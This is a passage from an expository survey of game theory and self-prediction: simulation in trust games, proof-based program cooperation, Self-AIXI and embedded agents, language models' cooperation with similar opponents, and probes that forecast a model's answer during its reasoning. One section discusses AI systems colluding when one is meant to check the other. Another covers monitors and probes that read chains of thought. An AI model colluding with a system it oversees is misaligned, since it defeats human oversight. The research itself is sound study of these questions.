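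This is enough to make simulation useless in a simple trust game. In their version, Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If his robot cooperates, each of them makes $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. A simulation costs $2,000. Suppose Bob uses a robot that always cooperates, and Alice simulates it. Bob would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still lend him the money. The same reasoning applies to 98%, and so on down to the point where lending no longer pays:

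20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 0, or *p* = 5/6.

Alice has already paid for the simulation when she decides whether to lend, so the $2,000 no longer affects her choice. She lends to a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time, and Bob makes about $33,000 on average instead of $20,000. But Alice only breaks even on the loan, so she can't recover the $2,000. She therefore doesn't simulate, Bob has no reason to use a cooperative robot, and she walks out.

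Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose she can lend the money through a safer arrangement, where each of them makes $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and the robot can steal only $25,000 if it defects. The robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen. Alice now prefers full trust to partial trust only if

20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) ≥ 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 75/85 ≈ 88.2%.

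If Bob lowers the cooperation rate below 88.2%, Alice switches to partial trust and he earns less. At 88.2%, full trust earns her about $5,900, which is more than the price of the simulation. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually uses the 88.2% robot, but 8% of the time he uses one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes chooses partial trust without simulating. With these payoffs, Alice gains about $3,400 on average and Bob gains about $17,200.

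The guarantee for generalized trust games therefore no longer holds. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this weaker kind of simulation can't help both players in any game where the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. The simulated player can respond harshly to every move but one, and leave the simulator with only slightly more from that move than they could have secured anyway. But simulation does help both players in a class of games with several levels of trust, if cooperation under full trust is valuable enough to the simulated player. It also helps in some games where the players must first agree on a project and then trust each other to carry it out.

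For the company with the password, the weaker simulation is better than the exact one, because the second founder can generate the password at random and the weaker simulation then reveals only that it is random. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to construct games in which the weaker kind of simulation makes both players better off and the exact kind doesn't. Working out whether simulation helps is still computationally hard in general. Every equilibrium of the original game also remains an equilibrium when simulation has any positive price, because Alice learns nothing new by simulating a robot whose probabilities she already knows.

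### Programs that read each other

Alice can read Bobble's program, but Bobble can't read hers. If both players act through programs that can read each other, they can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare. In a *program equilibrium*, each player submits a program, and neither could gain by submitting a different one. One example is a pair of identical programs that cooperate if the other program's text matches their own and defect otherwise. Each player earns 2 points. A player who submits any other program meets one that defects, and gets at most 1.

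But this depends on the programs' exact text. Critch points out that adding a comment to one of them, or writing it in another programming language, would make both defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a less fragile program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no other program can exploit it.

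It isn't obvious what two FairBots do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. In fact, they cooperate:

1. If it is provable that both cooperate, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot therefore cooperates.
3. So if it is provable that both cooperate, both cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that both cooperate, and so they do.

The same kind of self-fulfilling proof led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5, but here the result is good for both players. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it still works if they are written in different languages or use somewhat different proof systems.

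FairBot's search for a proof has no limit. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for limited searches shows that two programs that check only proofs of up to *k* characters also cooperate if *k* is large enough. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what these programs would do, and none of them at first gave the right answer with a valid argument. Most expected both searches to end without finding a proof. His result also covers programs with different designs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof of the other's cooperation within a limit that grows with the length of the other's program.

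A program that defected at the last moment, when the other could no longer react, would have different code, and the other program wouldn't have found a proof that it cooperates. This answers a causal decision theorist who might object that each program would do better to defect at that point.

The action a program takes when it finds no proof matters a great deal. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though they seem friendlier than FairBot and never exploit anyone. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it and defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions should adopt policies like FairBot's before they open their procedures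 to each other.

### A charge for the proof

Two FairBots are in equilibrium when computation is free. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) states this for several programs of this kind. The calculation below, which doesn't come from these papers, subtracts 0.1 points for each proof search. It subtracts nothing from programs that always do the same thing.

| Your program | Other always cooperates | Other always defects | Other is FairBot |
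|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Two FairBots earn 1.9 each. If one player switches to the program that always cooperates, the other's FairBot easily proves this and cooperates too. The player who switched avoids the charge for searching and so earns 2. The two FairBots are therefore no longer in equilibrium, however small the charge.

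Once one player always cooperates, the other should always defect and earn 3. The first player should then defect as well. If both always defect, neither can gain by switching, and each earns 1.

Making the search faster reduces the charge but doesn't restore the equilibrium. Critch and colleagues note that two such programs would finish almost instantly if the first candidate proof they tried were the right one. The gain from switching would then be tiny, so players might not bother to switch.

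Barasz and colleagues fault FairBot for cooperating with programs that always cooperate, when it could earn more by defecting. Their PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. Two PrudentBots cooperate with each other, but here too a charge for each proof search gives a player a reason to switch programs. PrudentBot searches for two proofs and also cooperates with FairBot, so a player who switches to FairBot saves the charge for one search.

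Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, shows that programs can still enforce an agreement by comparing texts when each step of computation reduces a player's payoff by a small percentage. In his equilibrium, each program checks whether the other has the expected text, and punishes it if not. A player who leaves out the check to save time has submitted a different text and gets punished, so the sensitivity to wording that makes these programs fragile also deters players from skipping the check. The result requires each player to get more from the agreement than from being punished. Fortnow gives an example where this condition fails because one player can get the same payoff by answering immediately, without computing anything.

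Proof-based cooperation can also persist despite the charge if players choose their programs at random. If the only options are the three programs in the table, it is an equilibrium for each player to submit FairBot 50% of the time, the always-cooperate program 40% of the time, and the always-defect program 10% of the time. Each program earns 1.8 on average against this mixture. As in the trust game, the charge determines how often players choose to defect (10% for a charge of 0.1) but not how often they check, which here means submitting FairBot.

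This mixture is no longer an equilibrium if players can also submit PrudentBot, which earns 2.1 by exploiting the programs that always cooperate. But the four programs have a better equilibrium, in which each player submits FairBot 85% of the time, the program that always cooperates 10%, and PrudentBot 5%. All three earn 1.9. A player who always cooperates saves 0.1 points by not searching, but loses 2 points in the 5% of games against PrudentBot, an average of 0.1 points per game, so a few programs that punish blind cooperation are enough to make checking worthwhile.

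### Players whose plans may leak

Prediction can also encourage cooperation when it is unreliable and nobody pays for it. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two firms that can each cooperate or sue the other. Suing earns a firm a small reward *r*, and being sued costs it a large penalty *p*. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision leaks with probability *ε*. If a firm expects the other to cooperate, but to sue if it learns that a lawsuit is coming, then cooperating is worth 0 and suing is worth *r* − *εp*. Cooperation is rational if

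*εp* > *r*.

For example, with a reward of $1 million, a penalty of $50 million and a 5% chance of a leak, suing costs the firm $1.5 million on average.

Neither firm has to randomize here. Alice sometimes skips the simulation to save the $7,000, but a leak costs the other firm nothing. Unlike players in a program equilibrium, the firms also don't need to know each other's full plans.

But cooperation depends heavily on what the firms believe. Halpern and Pass assume that everyone is rational and believes the others would stay rational too. They show that this rules out very little if players may hold any belief about how others would respond to a change of plan. The assumptions exclude a strategy only if its highest possible payoff is below the lowest possible payoff of some alternative, and the same test then applies to the strategies that remain. In the lawsuit game, this excludes neither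 cooperating nor suing.

People may be translucent in this sense too, since guilt can show in a person's face. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses this idea to explain why people in experiments cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games more often than standard theory predicts.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs with only partial information about each other. They are interested in unwelcome cooperation, such as two AI systems colluding when one is supposed to check the other. In their model, a designer decides how much each program can learn about its opponent. More transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. It also led to more cooperation when programs that earned more became more common over time. A designer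 who wants one AI system to report another's misconduct may therefore have reason to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

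## Agents that predict their own actions instead of planning

An agent that makes a long series of choices has to predict its own later choices, because the value of one step often depends on the next. A chess player considering a knight sacrifice needs to know whether they will find the right follow-up. They could work out the best follow-up now, and the best move after that, and so on to the end of the game, but it takes less effort to predict what they will probably do from how they usually play.

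AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealized agent that plans every action in full. It treats every environment that a computer program could generate as possible. An environment whose shortest program is *K* bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−*K*, so simpler environments count for more, and AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. Before each action, it calculates the average reward across the weighted environments for every policy it could follow from then on, and takes the first action of the best policy. Its definition assumes that computation uses no time or other resources, and no real computer could run it.

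### A forecast in place of a plan

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent in 2023 that predicts its later actions instead of planning them. They call it Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it holds beliefs about which environment it is in. It also holds beliefs about which policy it is itself following, and it updates these by watching its own actions. It values an action *a* after a history *h* as

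*Q*(*h*, *a*) = Σ over *π* and *ν* of *ω*(*π* | *h*) × *w*(*ν* | *h*) × *Q_ν^π*(*h*, *a*),

and takes the action with the highest value. Here *ω*(*π* | *h*) is the probability that the agent follows policy *π*, and *w*(*ν* | *h*) is the probability that it is in environment *ν*. The last factor is the reward it would get in *ν* by taking *a* now and following *π* afterward, with later rewards counting for less. AIXI's formula has the best possible policy where this one has an average over the policies the agent might be following.

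Suppose a robot plays a two-step game over and over. At the first step, it either accepts a sure payment of 6 or enters a room with two boxes. At the second step, it either collects the 6 or opens one of the boxes. One box holds 10 and the other is empty, and the robot knows which is which. AIXI plans backward from the second step. It would open the full box, so entering the room is worth 10, and it enters.

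Self-AIXI predicts what it would do in the room. Suppose it assigns a 40% probability to always opening the full box and 60% to opening a box at random. It then has a 70% chance, by its own forecast, of opening the full box, so it values the room at 7 and goes in too. Once inside, it compares the full box's value of 10 with the other box's 0 and opens the full box. After observing this choice, it raises its forecast to 79% for the next game, and to 86% after a second game.

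The robot chooses its next action by comparing the available actions and taking the best one, and uses its forecast only for later actions. Its record is therefore more informative than that of the diner who orders pizza because they predicted they would.

With four options at each of ten steps, a planner has to choose among more than a million sequences of actions, while Self-AIXI compares four options at a time. It still has to estimate the reward its usual behavior would bring, but Catt and colleagues point out that this is typically easier than estimating the reward from the best possible behavior. A planner also discards most of its work after each new observation and starts again, whereas a self-model keeps the results. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero already works partly this way, since its developers train it to predict the moves its own search would pick. Catt and colleagues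 wanted a theory of when self-prediction is good enough.

### When the forecast catches up with the plan

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. More exactly, take the value of the best policy according to the agent's beliefs about its environment, and subtract the value of Self-AIXI's policy. On the histories that Self-AIXI generates, the expected difference goes to zero. The proof needs three assumptions:

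- The true environment is among those the agent considers.
- Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers.
- The agent is *sensible off-policy*, which limits how badly it may forecast its behavior after actions it doesn't normally take.

Stated exactly, the third assumption limits the *shortfall*, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the behavior the agent forecasts. On average, the shortfall after the available action that makes it largest may be at most 1 + *α* times the shortfall after the agent's usual action, where 1 + *α* must be less than 1/*γ*. The discount factor *γ* is the value of a reward at the next step relative to the same reward now. If *γ* is 0.9, the shortfall may be at most about 11% larger than after the usual action.

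The proof has two stages. By the second assumption, the agent gets better and better at predicting itself. Once its forecast matches what it does, choosing the best next action no longer improves on the forecast, so no single change to its behavior would help. The third assumption then rules out that a series of changes would help much. If the best single change is worth less than *β*, the whole shortfall is less than

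*β* / (1 − *γ*(1 + *α*)).

For example, with *β* = 0.01, *γ* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.05, the shortfall is less than 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This compares Self-AIXI with AIXI by what they believe about the environment. To show that Self-AIXI also does as well as AIXI in the true environment, Catt and colleagues had to assume that Self-AIXI's experience would let it predict accurately what would happen if it acted like AIXI. They also left open whether any interesting set of policies contains Self-AIXI's own. They expected the third assumption to hold except in some exotic cases.

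The experiments tested the idea in five small environments, using an existing approximation of AIXI that estimates the value of each action by simulating possible futures. In the original version, the simulated agent acts at random once it passes the part of the future that the program has searched. In the new version, it instead follows the predictions of a learned self-model. Both versions ran 500 simulations before each action. The table shows the average reward per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

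| Environment | Random simulated actions | Self-predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction helped in the first three environments and made no significant difference in the other two. Each result comes from a single run. Both versions search, so the experiment shows that a self-model can make search more efficient, but not that it can replace search. Giving both versions the same number of simulations also doesn't equalize their computation, because consulting a self-model takes more computation than picking an action at random.

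### A forecast that the agent never tests

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) proved in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the third assumption can fail for the kind of agent the theorem was meant for. They consider agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on a prediction of their own behavior after that. Self-AIXI is the one-step case. For any fixed number of steps, there is a computable environment, and a programming language for measuring simplicity, for which the agent never comes to act as well as its beliefs would allow. This happens even though its hypotheses include both the true environment and its own policy.

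Their proof builds on what Jan Leike and Hutter called *dogmatic beliefs*. An agent may believe that any departure from its usual behavior would end badly. Because it never departs, it never finds out otherwise. The robot's mistaken prediction of its own behavior can go uncorrected in the same way, although the robot's game isn't their construction.

Suppose the robot starts out 10% confident that it would open the full box and 90% confident that it would open a box at random. It forecasts a 55% chance of opening the full box and values the room at 5.5, so it accepts the 6. Because it doesn't enter the room, it learns nothing about what it would do there. Policies that accept the 6 and would open the full box fit everything it has seen as well as policies that accept the 6 and would open a box at random. Their relative weights therefore never change, and the robot keeps accepting 6 when it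 could have 10.

The robot correctly predicts everything it actually does. Its one mistaken forecast is about a room it never enters, where it would in fact compare the boxes and open the full one. Acting on this forecast keeps the robot from discovering that it is false. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, the agent makes the spurious proof's conclusion true by acting on it.

The game also shows how the third assumption fails. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's shortfall is about 26% larger after entering the room than after accepting the 6, but the theorem allows it to be at most 11% larger.

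A robot that planned two steps ahead would compare the boxes before entering, and it would go in. But if the boxes were behind a second room, it would have to forecast its choice again, and planning any fixed number of steps ahead leads to the same problem in some longer game. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents avoid this problem if the number of steps they plan ahead grows without limit over time, but the planning then takes more and more computation.

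In this game, occasional random actions are a remedy that takes less computation. If the robot entered the room by chance and then chose normally, it would open the full box and raise its forecast to 59%. After a second such visit, the forecast would be 65%, and the robot would start entering on purpose. In Catt and colleagues' experiment, both agents took random actions, about 200 in 10,000 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether this trap occurs without them.

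Meulemans and colleagues' result depends on the choice of programming language, because the language determines which policies count as simple and get high starting weights. The result shows that, contrary to expectation, problems aren't limited to exotic cases, but it doesn't show how often a reasonable self-model would cause them.

### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Its actions teach it only about its policy, and its observations teach it only about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues propose *embedded Bayesian agents*, which drop this separation. Their hypotheses are whole *universes*, and each universe *λ* gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for what it observes. Taking an action *a* after a history *h* therefore changes the agent's beliefs about everything at once:

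*w*(*λ* | *h*, *a*) = *w*(*λ* | *h*) × *λ*(*a* | *h*) / *ρ*(*a* | *h*),

where *ρ*(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the agent gave to taking *a*. Universes in which the agent was likely to take that action gain weight.

This matters when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two robots from the same factory play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the previous section: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. One robot thinks it equally likely that the factory builds only cooperators or only defectors. It cooperates because it expects 2 from cooperating, which would imply that the factory builds cooperators, and 1 from defecting, which would imply that the factory builds defectors.

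A robot with Self-AIXI's separate beliefs would learn only about itself from the same thought. It would still give its partner a 50% chance of cooperating. It would therefore expect a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect.

The embedded robot predicts its partner's choice from its own at no cost, whereas Alice had to pay $7,000 for a simulation. It reasons by evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues chose partly because it allows such cooperation and because it suits current AI models, which learn how likely one thing is given another and can't easily represent an outside intervention.

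They also argue that such beliefs aren't arbitrary, because AI agents often run on the same underlying model, and agents built separately may arrive at the same solution to a problem. An agent that favors simplicity also gives more weight to a universe with two copies of one program than to a universe with any particular pair of different programs, because the first has a shorter description. But there are many such pairs, and together they could outweigh the copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with AIXI's kind of starting weights, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment, whatever the programming language. How likely the agent should think it is that it faces a copy still depends on the language.

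### Beliefs that have to include the believer

The agent can learn to predict its universe only if it initially considered that universe possible. Its beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give the true universe, including the agent itself, a probability above zero. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition in 1993 for players in repeated games. When the condition holds, the agent's predictions almost certainly converge to the true probabilities.

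Suppose each of two players considers a list of strategies that the other might follow, and works out the best reply. It is hard to ensure that each list includes the strategy the other player actually follows. If one player's best reply isn't on the other's list, we can add it. But the longer list changes the other player's beliefs, which may change their best reply to something that isn't on the first player's list, and so on. AIXI has this problem with other AIXIs because it considers only environments that a program could generate, and no program can generate one that contains AIXI.

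*Reflective oracles* solve the problem in theory. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than *p*?", where the program may consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

This last rule covers programs that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never print 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is consistent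 with the rules. Perdomo's forecaster handles a contrary box in a similar way, by randomizing between two forecasts.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses such an oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies of players whose beliefs range over that same set. Players with these beliefs learn to predict each other, and in a known repeated game their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also use the oracle to build a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which answers the question Catt and colleagues left open. Such an agent can still get stuck like the robot, because Meulemans and colleagues' counterexample satisfies the grain-of-truth condition.

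None of this makes self-prediction computationally easy. A computer can approach a reflective oracle's answers through successively better guesses, but it can never determine how close they are, so an agent that spends computation on each guess wouldn't know when to stop.

### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Meulemans and colleagues use these ideas to define a new kind of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, two conditions hold for every agent:

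- Its policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, counting its actions as evidence about the other agents.
- Its beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens.

Embedded Bayesian agents in a repeated game provably come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and don't rule out any action in advance.

In their main example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round, so neither fears retaliation. Let *α* be the probability each gives at the start to facing a copy of itself. Otherwise, it assumes that its opponent's policy is an independent draw from some range of policies. Let *m_k* be the share of that range that would defect in each of the first *k* rounds against an opponent who also defects. After *k* rounds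 in which both defect, the probability of facing a copy is

*α* / (*α* + (1 − *α*)*m_k*).

Cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting if the opponent is a copy of the agent, and 1 point less if the opponent is independent. So the agent cooperates when the probability that its opponent is a copy is above one half.

Suppose *α* is 20%, and the shares of the range that would defect for at least one, two and three rounds are 50%, 30% and 20%. The probability of facing a copy rises from 20% to 33%, 45% and then 56%. The agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. If 30% of the range would defect forever, the probability would never rise above 45%, and two identical agents would keep defecting. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, and the agents' starting beliefs determine which one they reach.

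Causal decision theorists make their usual objection that cooperating is evidence that the opponent will cooperate but doesn't cause it to, since the two players choose separately even in the universes the agent considers possible. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with separate beliefs can also learn to cooperate in this game, but only by falsely believing that its environment copies its moves.

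The objection becomes stronger once the agents have settled down, because each is then practically certain that it will cooperate and no longer observes what would happen if it defected. If an agent is fully certain, the probability that its opponent defects given that it defects is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues define this probability by taking the limit of beliefs in which both agents defect with a smaller and smaller probability. The agent therefore still believes that its opponent would match a defection, but it never tests this, just as the robot never tests what it would do in the room. If an electrical fault made one agent defect, its copy would still cooperate, and the faulty agent would get 3.

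A defender of cooperation can reply that a fault isn't a decision, and that two agents running the same program on the same inputs can't reach different choices by reasoning. As in Newcomb's problem, both sides can agree that the cooperative program is the better one to build and disagree only about what an existing agent should choose.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, outside repeated games with known payoffs, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Knowing that agents are in such an equilibrium therefore does little to predict their behavior. For example, an agent that expects disaster from every alternative has no reason to change, and because it never tries them, it sees nothing that contradicts its belief. The paper also defines a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which all the agents share one account of how their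 choices are connected. Cooperation between copies of an agent is an equilibrium under both definitions.

### Telling language models how similar they are

Language models often meet copies or near copies of themselves, since many AI agents run on a few popular models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether models cooperate more when told how similar their opponent is to them. In the first experiment, they gave nine models a single Prisoner's Dilemma with an arbitrary similarity score between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten points. They sampled each model's decision ten times at each score.

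When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected practically every time. With a score, the models differed:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Never at first and always at the end, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Never at first and always at the end, with a gradual change |
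| Qwen 3.5 27B | Never at first and always at the end |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. With only ten samples per score, an observed rate of 70% has a standard error of about 14 points, so small differences between models mean little, but the contrast between always and never is too large to be chance.

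Kundu and colleagues also had another language model classify the models' written reasons. Self-interest was an important reason at every score, and concern for the other player's payoff was rare. The argument that similar players would reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the texts. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal decision theorist and treated its opponent as a separate decision maker even at a score of 100%. The researchers mention that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models favored evidential decision theory more.

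Many of the models took the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice as they did. Most often they assumed that an opponent who didn't match would defect, and a few times that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. This assumption changes how high the score, *s*, must be for cooperation to be better. With the payoffs used above, cooperating is worth 2*s* in both cases. If an opponent who doesn't match always defects, defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when *s* is above 50%. If such an opponent does the opposite, defecting is worth *s* + 3(1 − *s*), so cooperation is better when *s* is above 75%.

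Some models cooperated much less when the instructions described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players.

In later experiments, the researchers computed real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers on existing tests, including moral dilemmas, science questions and personality questionnaires. Which test the score came from made little or no difference, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. This is hard to defend on either theory, because a causal theorist would ignore any score, while an evidential theorist would want to know whether the score helps predict the opponent's choice in this game, and agreement on science questions may be a very weak predictor.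 When the models judged similarity themselves by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they consistently rated themselves highly similar and cooperated more reliably.

A model that cooperates because of an unexplained number is also easy to exploit. An opponent that reports a score of 100% and then defects gets 3 points, while the model gets 0.

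## Language models whose answer can be read before they finish reasoning

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token takes computation. Many of them write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, so a model may produce thousands of tokens to choose among four options. The model's operator can count these tokens to measure exactly how much computation the reasoning takes. A small program can sometimes predict the answer from the numbers inside the model while the model is still reasoning, or even before it starts.

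### How a probe reads an answer

As a model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from these numbers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a very simple probe for yes-or-no questions. The researchers let the model answer many questions in full and record its activations just before the reasoning begins. They average the activations separately for the questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no", then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point in that direction.

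Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear classifiers, or probes, to predict Llama 3.1 8B's answers before it reasons. One question was whether osteoclasts, a type of cell, deposit bone or break it down. The model wrote two sentences about the cells and then chose "break it down". The probe receives only the activations at the last token of the question, from the 18th of the model's 32 layers, and is trained to predict the answer the model gave after reasoning. If the model had reasoned its way to "deposit", the probe would have been trained to predict "deposit", even though that is wrong.

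The probe always has a favorite option, including on questions where the activations reveal little about the answer. Ashok and May therefore let it decline, using a method based on *conformal prediction*, which calibrates a classifier's confidence on examples it didn't train on:

1. Run the model in full on a fresh set of questions, and record the probe's favorite option and the probability it gives that option.
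2. Find the lowest threshold such that, among favorites at or above it, at least 90% match the model's eventual answer.
3. For a new question, return the favorite if its probability reaches the threshold. Otherwise, let the model reason as usual.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 calibration questions reach a probability of 0.7, and 520 of those favorites (87%) match. Only 400 questions reach 0.8, and 364 of those favorites (91%) match. If these were the only two thresholds, the probe would use 0.8 and answer 40% of questions. If no threshold reaches 90%, the probe answers no questions.

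Standard conformal prediction guarantees its error rate on new questions if they come from the same mix as the calibration questions. Taking the lowest threshold that passes is slightly optimistic, because a threshold can pass by luck. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes a stricter method, Learn-then-Test, which keeps the error rate below a target with a stated level of confidence. These guarantees no longer apply if the mix of questions changes. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes a method that needs no calibration data. It accumulates evidence while the model reasons, and its guarantee about the stopping signal holds at every point where the model might stop.

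### Forecasts from the question alone

Ashok and May tested their probes on 27 datasets, covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact-checking. When the probe was confident, the system returned the probe's forecast and the model wrote nothing. This reduced computation by 65% on average, though by only 4.7% on one dataset. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average, and the largest loss was 1.34 points.

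These answers were easier to forecast than most because Ashok and May reduced each multiple-choice question to the right option and one wrong option. Most of the other tasks also had only two possible answers, so a random guess would often have matched the model's answer.

Having two options also helps explain why accuracy could rise. Ashok and May found that the probe tends to mispredict the model on questions the model gets wrong, and with two options, a forecast that differs from a wrong answer is right. Suppose the probe forecasts 1,000 answers and mispredicts 100, and the model would have been wrong on 60 of those. Using the forecasts instead of the model's answers then corrects 60 answers and makes 40 wrong, so accuracy rises by two percentage points. With four options the benefit would be smaller, since the forecast could be a different wrong answer.

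The probes did little better than chance when Ashok and May trained them to forecast from the question whether the model would be wrong. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, had more success with math problems by letting the model start reasoning first. After four tokens, his probe forecast with 76% accuracy whether Qwen3-8B would be right. A probe that could only tell easy problems from hard ones would have been right about 77% of the time, because the model solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones. But David's probe detected more than difficulty, since it ranked a solution that would succeed above one that would fail 77% of the time among easy problems alone and 72% of the time among hard ones.

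Ashok and May's probes matched the model somewhat less often when its output was longer, although the correlation was weak (about −0.06). If reasoning affects the answer at all, some answers must depend on text the model hasn't written yet, which a probe that reads only the question can't take into account. Longer reasoning probably has more opportunities to change the answer. This limits how much compute the probes can save, because the longest chains of thought also use the most compute.

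The same method can forecast behavior other than answers. For about 83% of a set of harmless and malicious requests, the probes gave a confident forecast of whether the model would refuse, and over 90% of those forecasts were right.

### Reading the answer during the reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to forecast the final answer throughout the chain of thought, in three ways:

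- An *attention probe* reads the activations of all the tokens so far and learns which ones deserve the most weight. On R1 it averaged 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a probe that read one token at a time.
- *Forced answering* cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately.
- A *monitor*, which is another language model, reads the text so far and either names the answer it seems to be heading for or reports that it is too early to tell.

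The monitor uses only the text, while the other two methods also use the model's internal state. On MMLU-Redux, a four-option test of general knowledge, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. In response to one history question, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had given R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before R1 wrote any of this.

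On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed during the reasoning. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227 respectively, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the answers of small versions of R1 became readable later than those of the full model.

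Visible changes of mind often seem to be real. In R1's answers to MMLU-Redux, backtracking and sudden realizations were about twice as common per step when the probe had not been confident throughout. On a question about Python, the probe predicted an answer that would be right for version 2 until the reasoning reached a difference in version 3, at which point the text and the prediction changed together.

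Stopping the model once the probe was confident enough cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. For R1, stopping early can cut token use by 68% on MMLU-Redux with a confidence threshold of 95%, and by 50% on GPQA-Diamond with a threshold of 80%, while losing about 3% of the correct answers.

### When does the answer settle?

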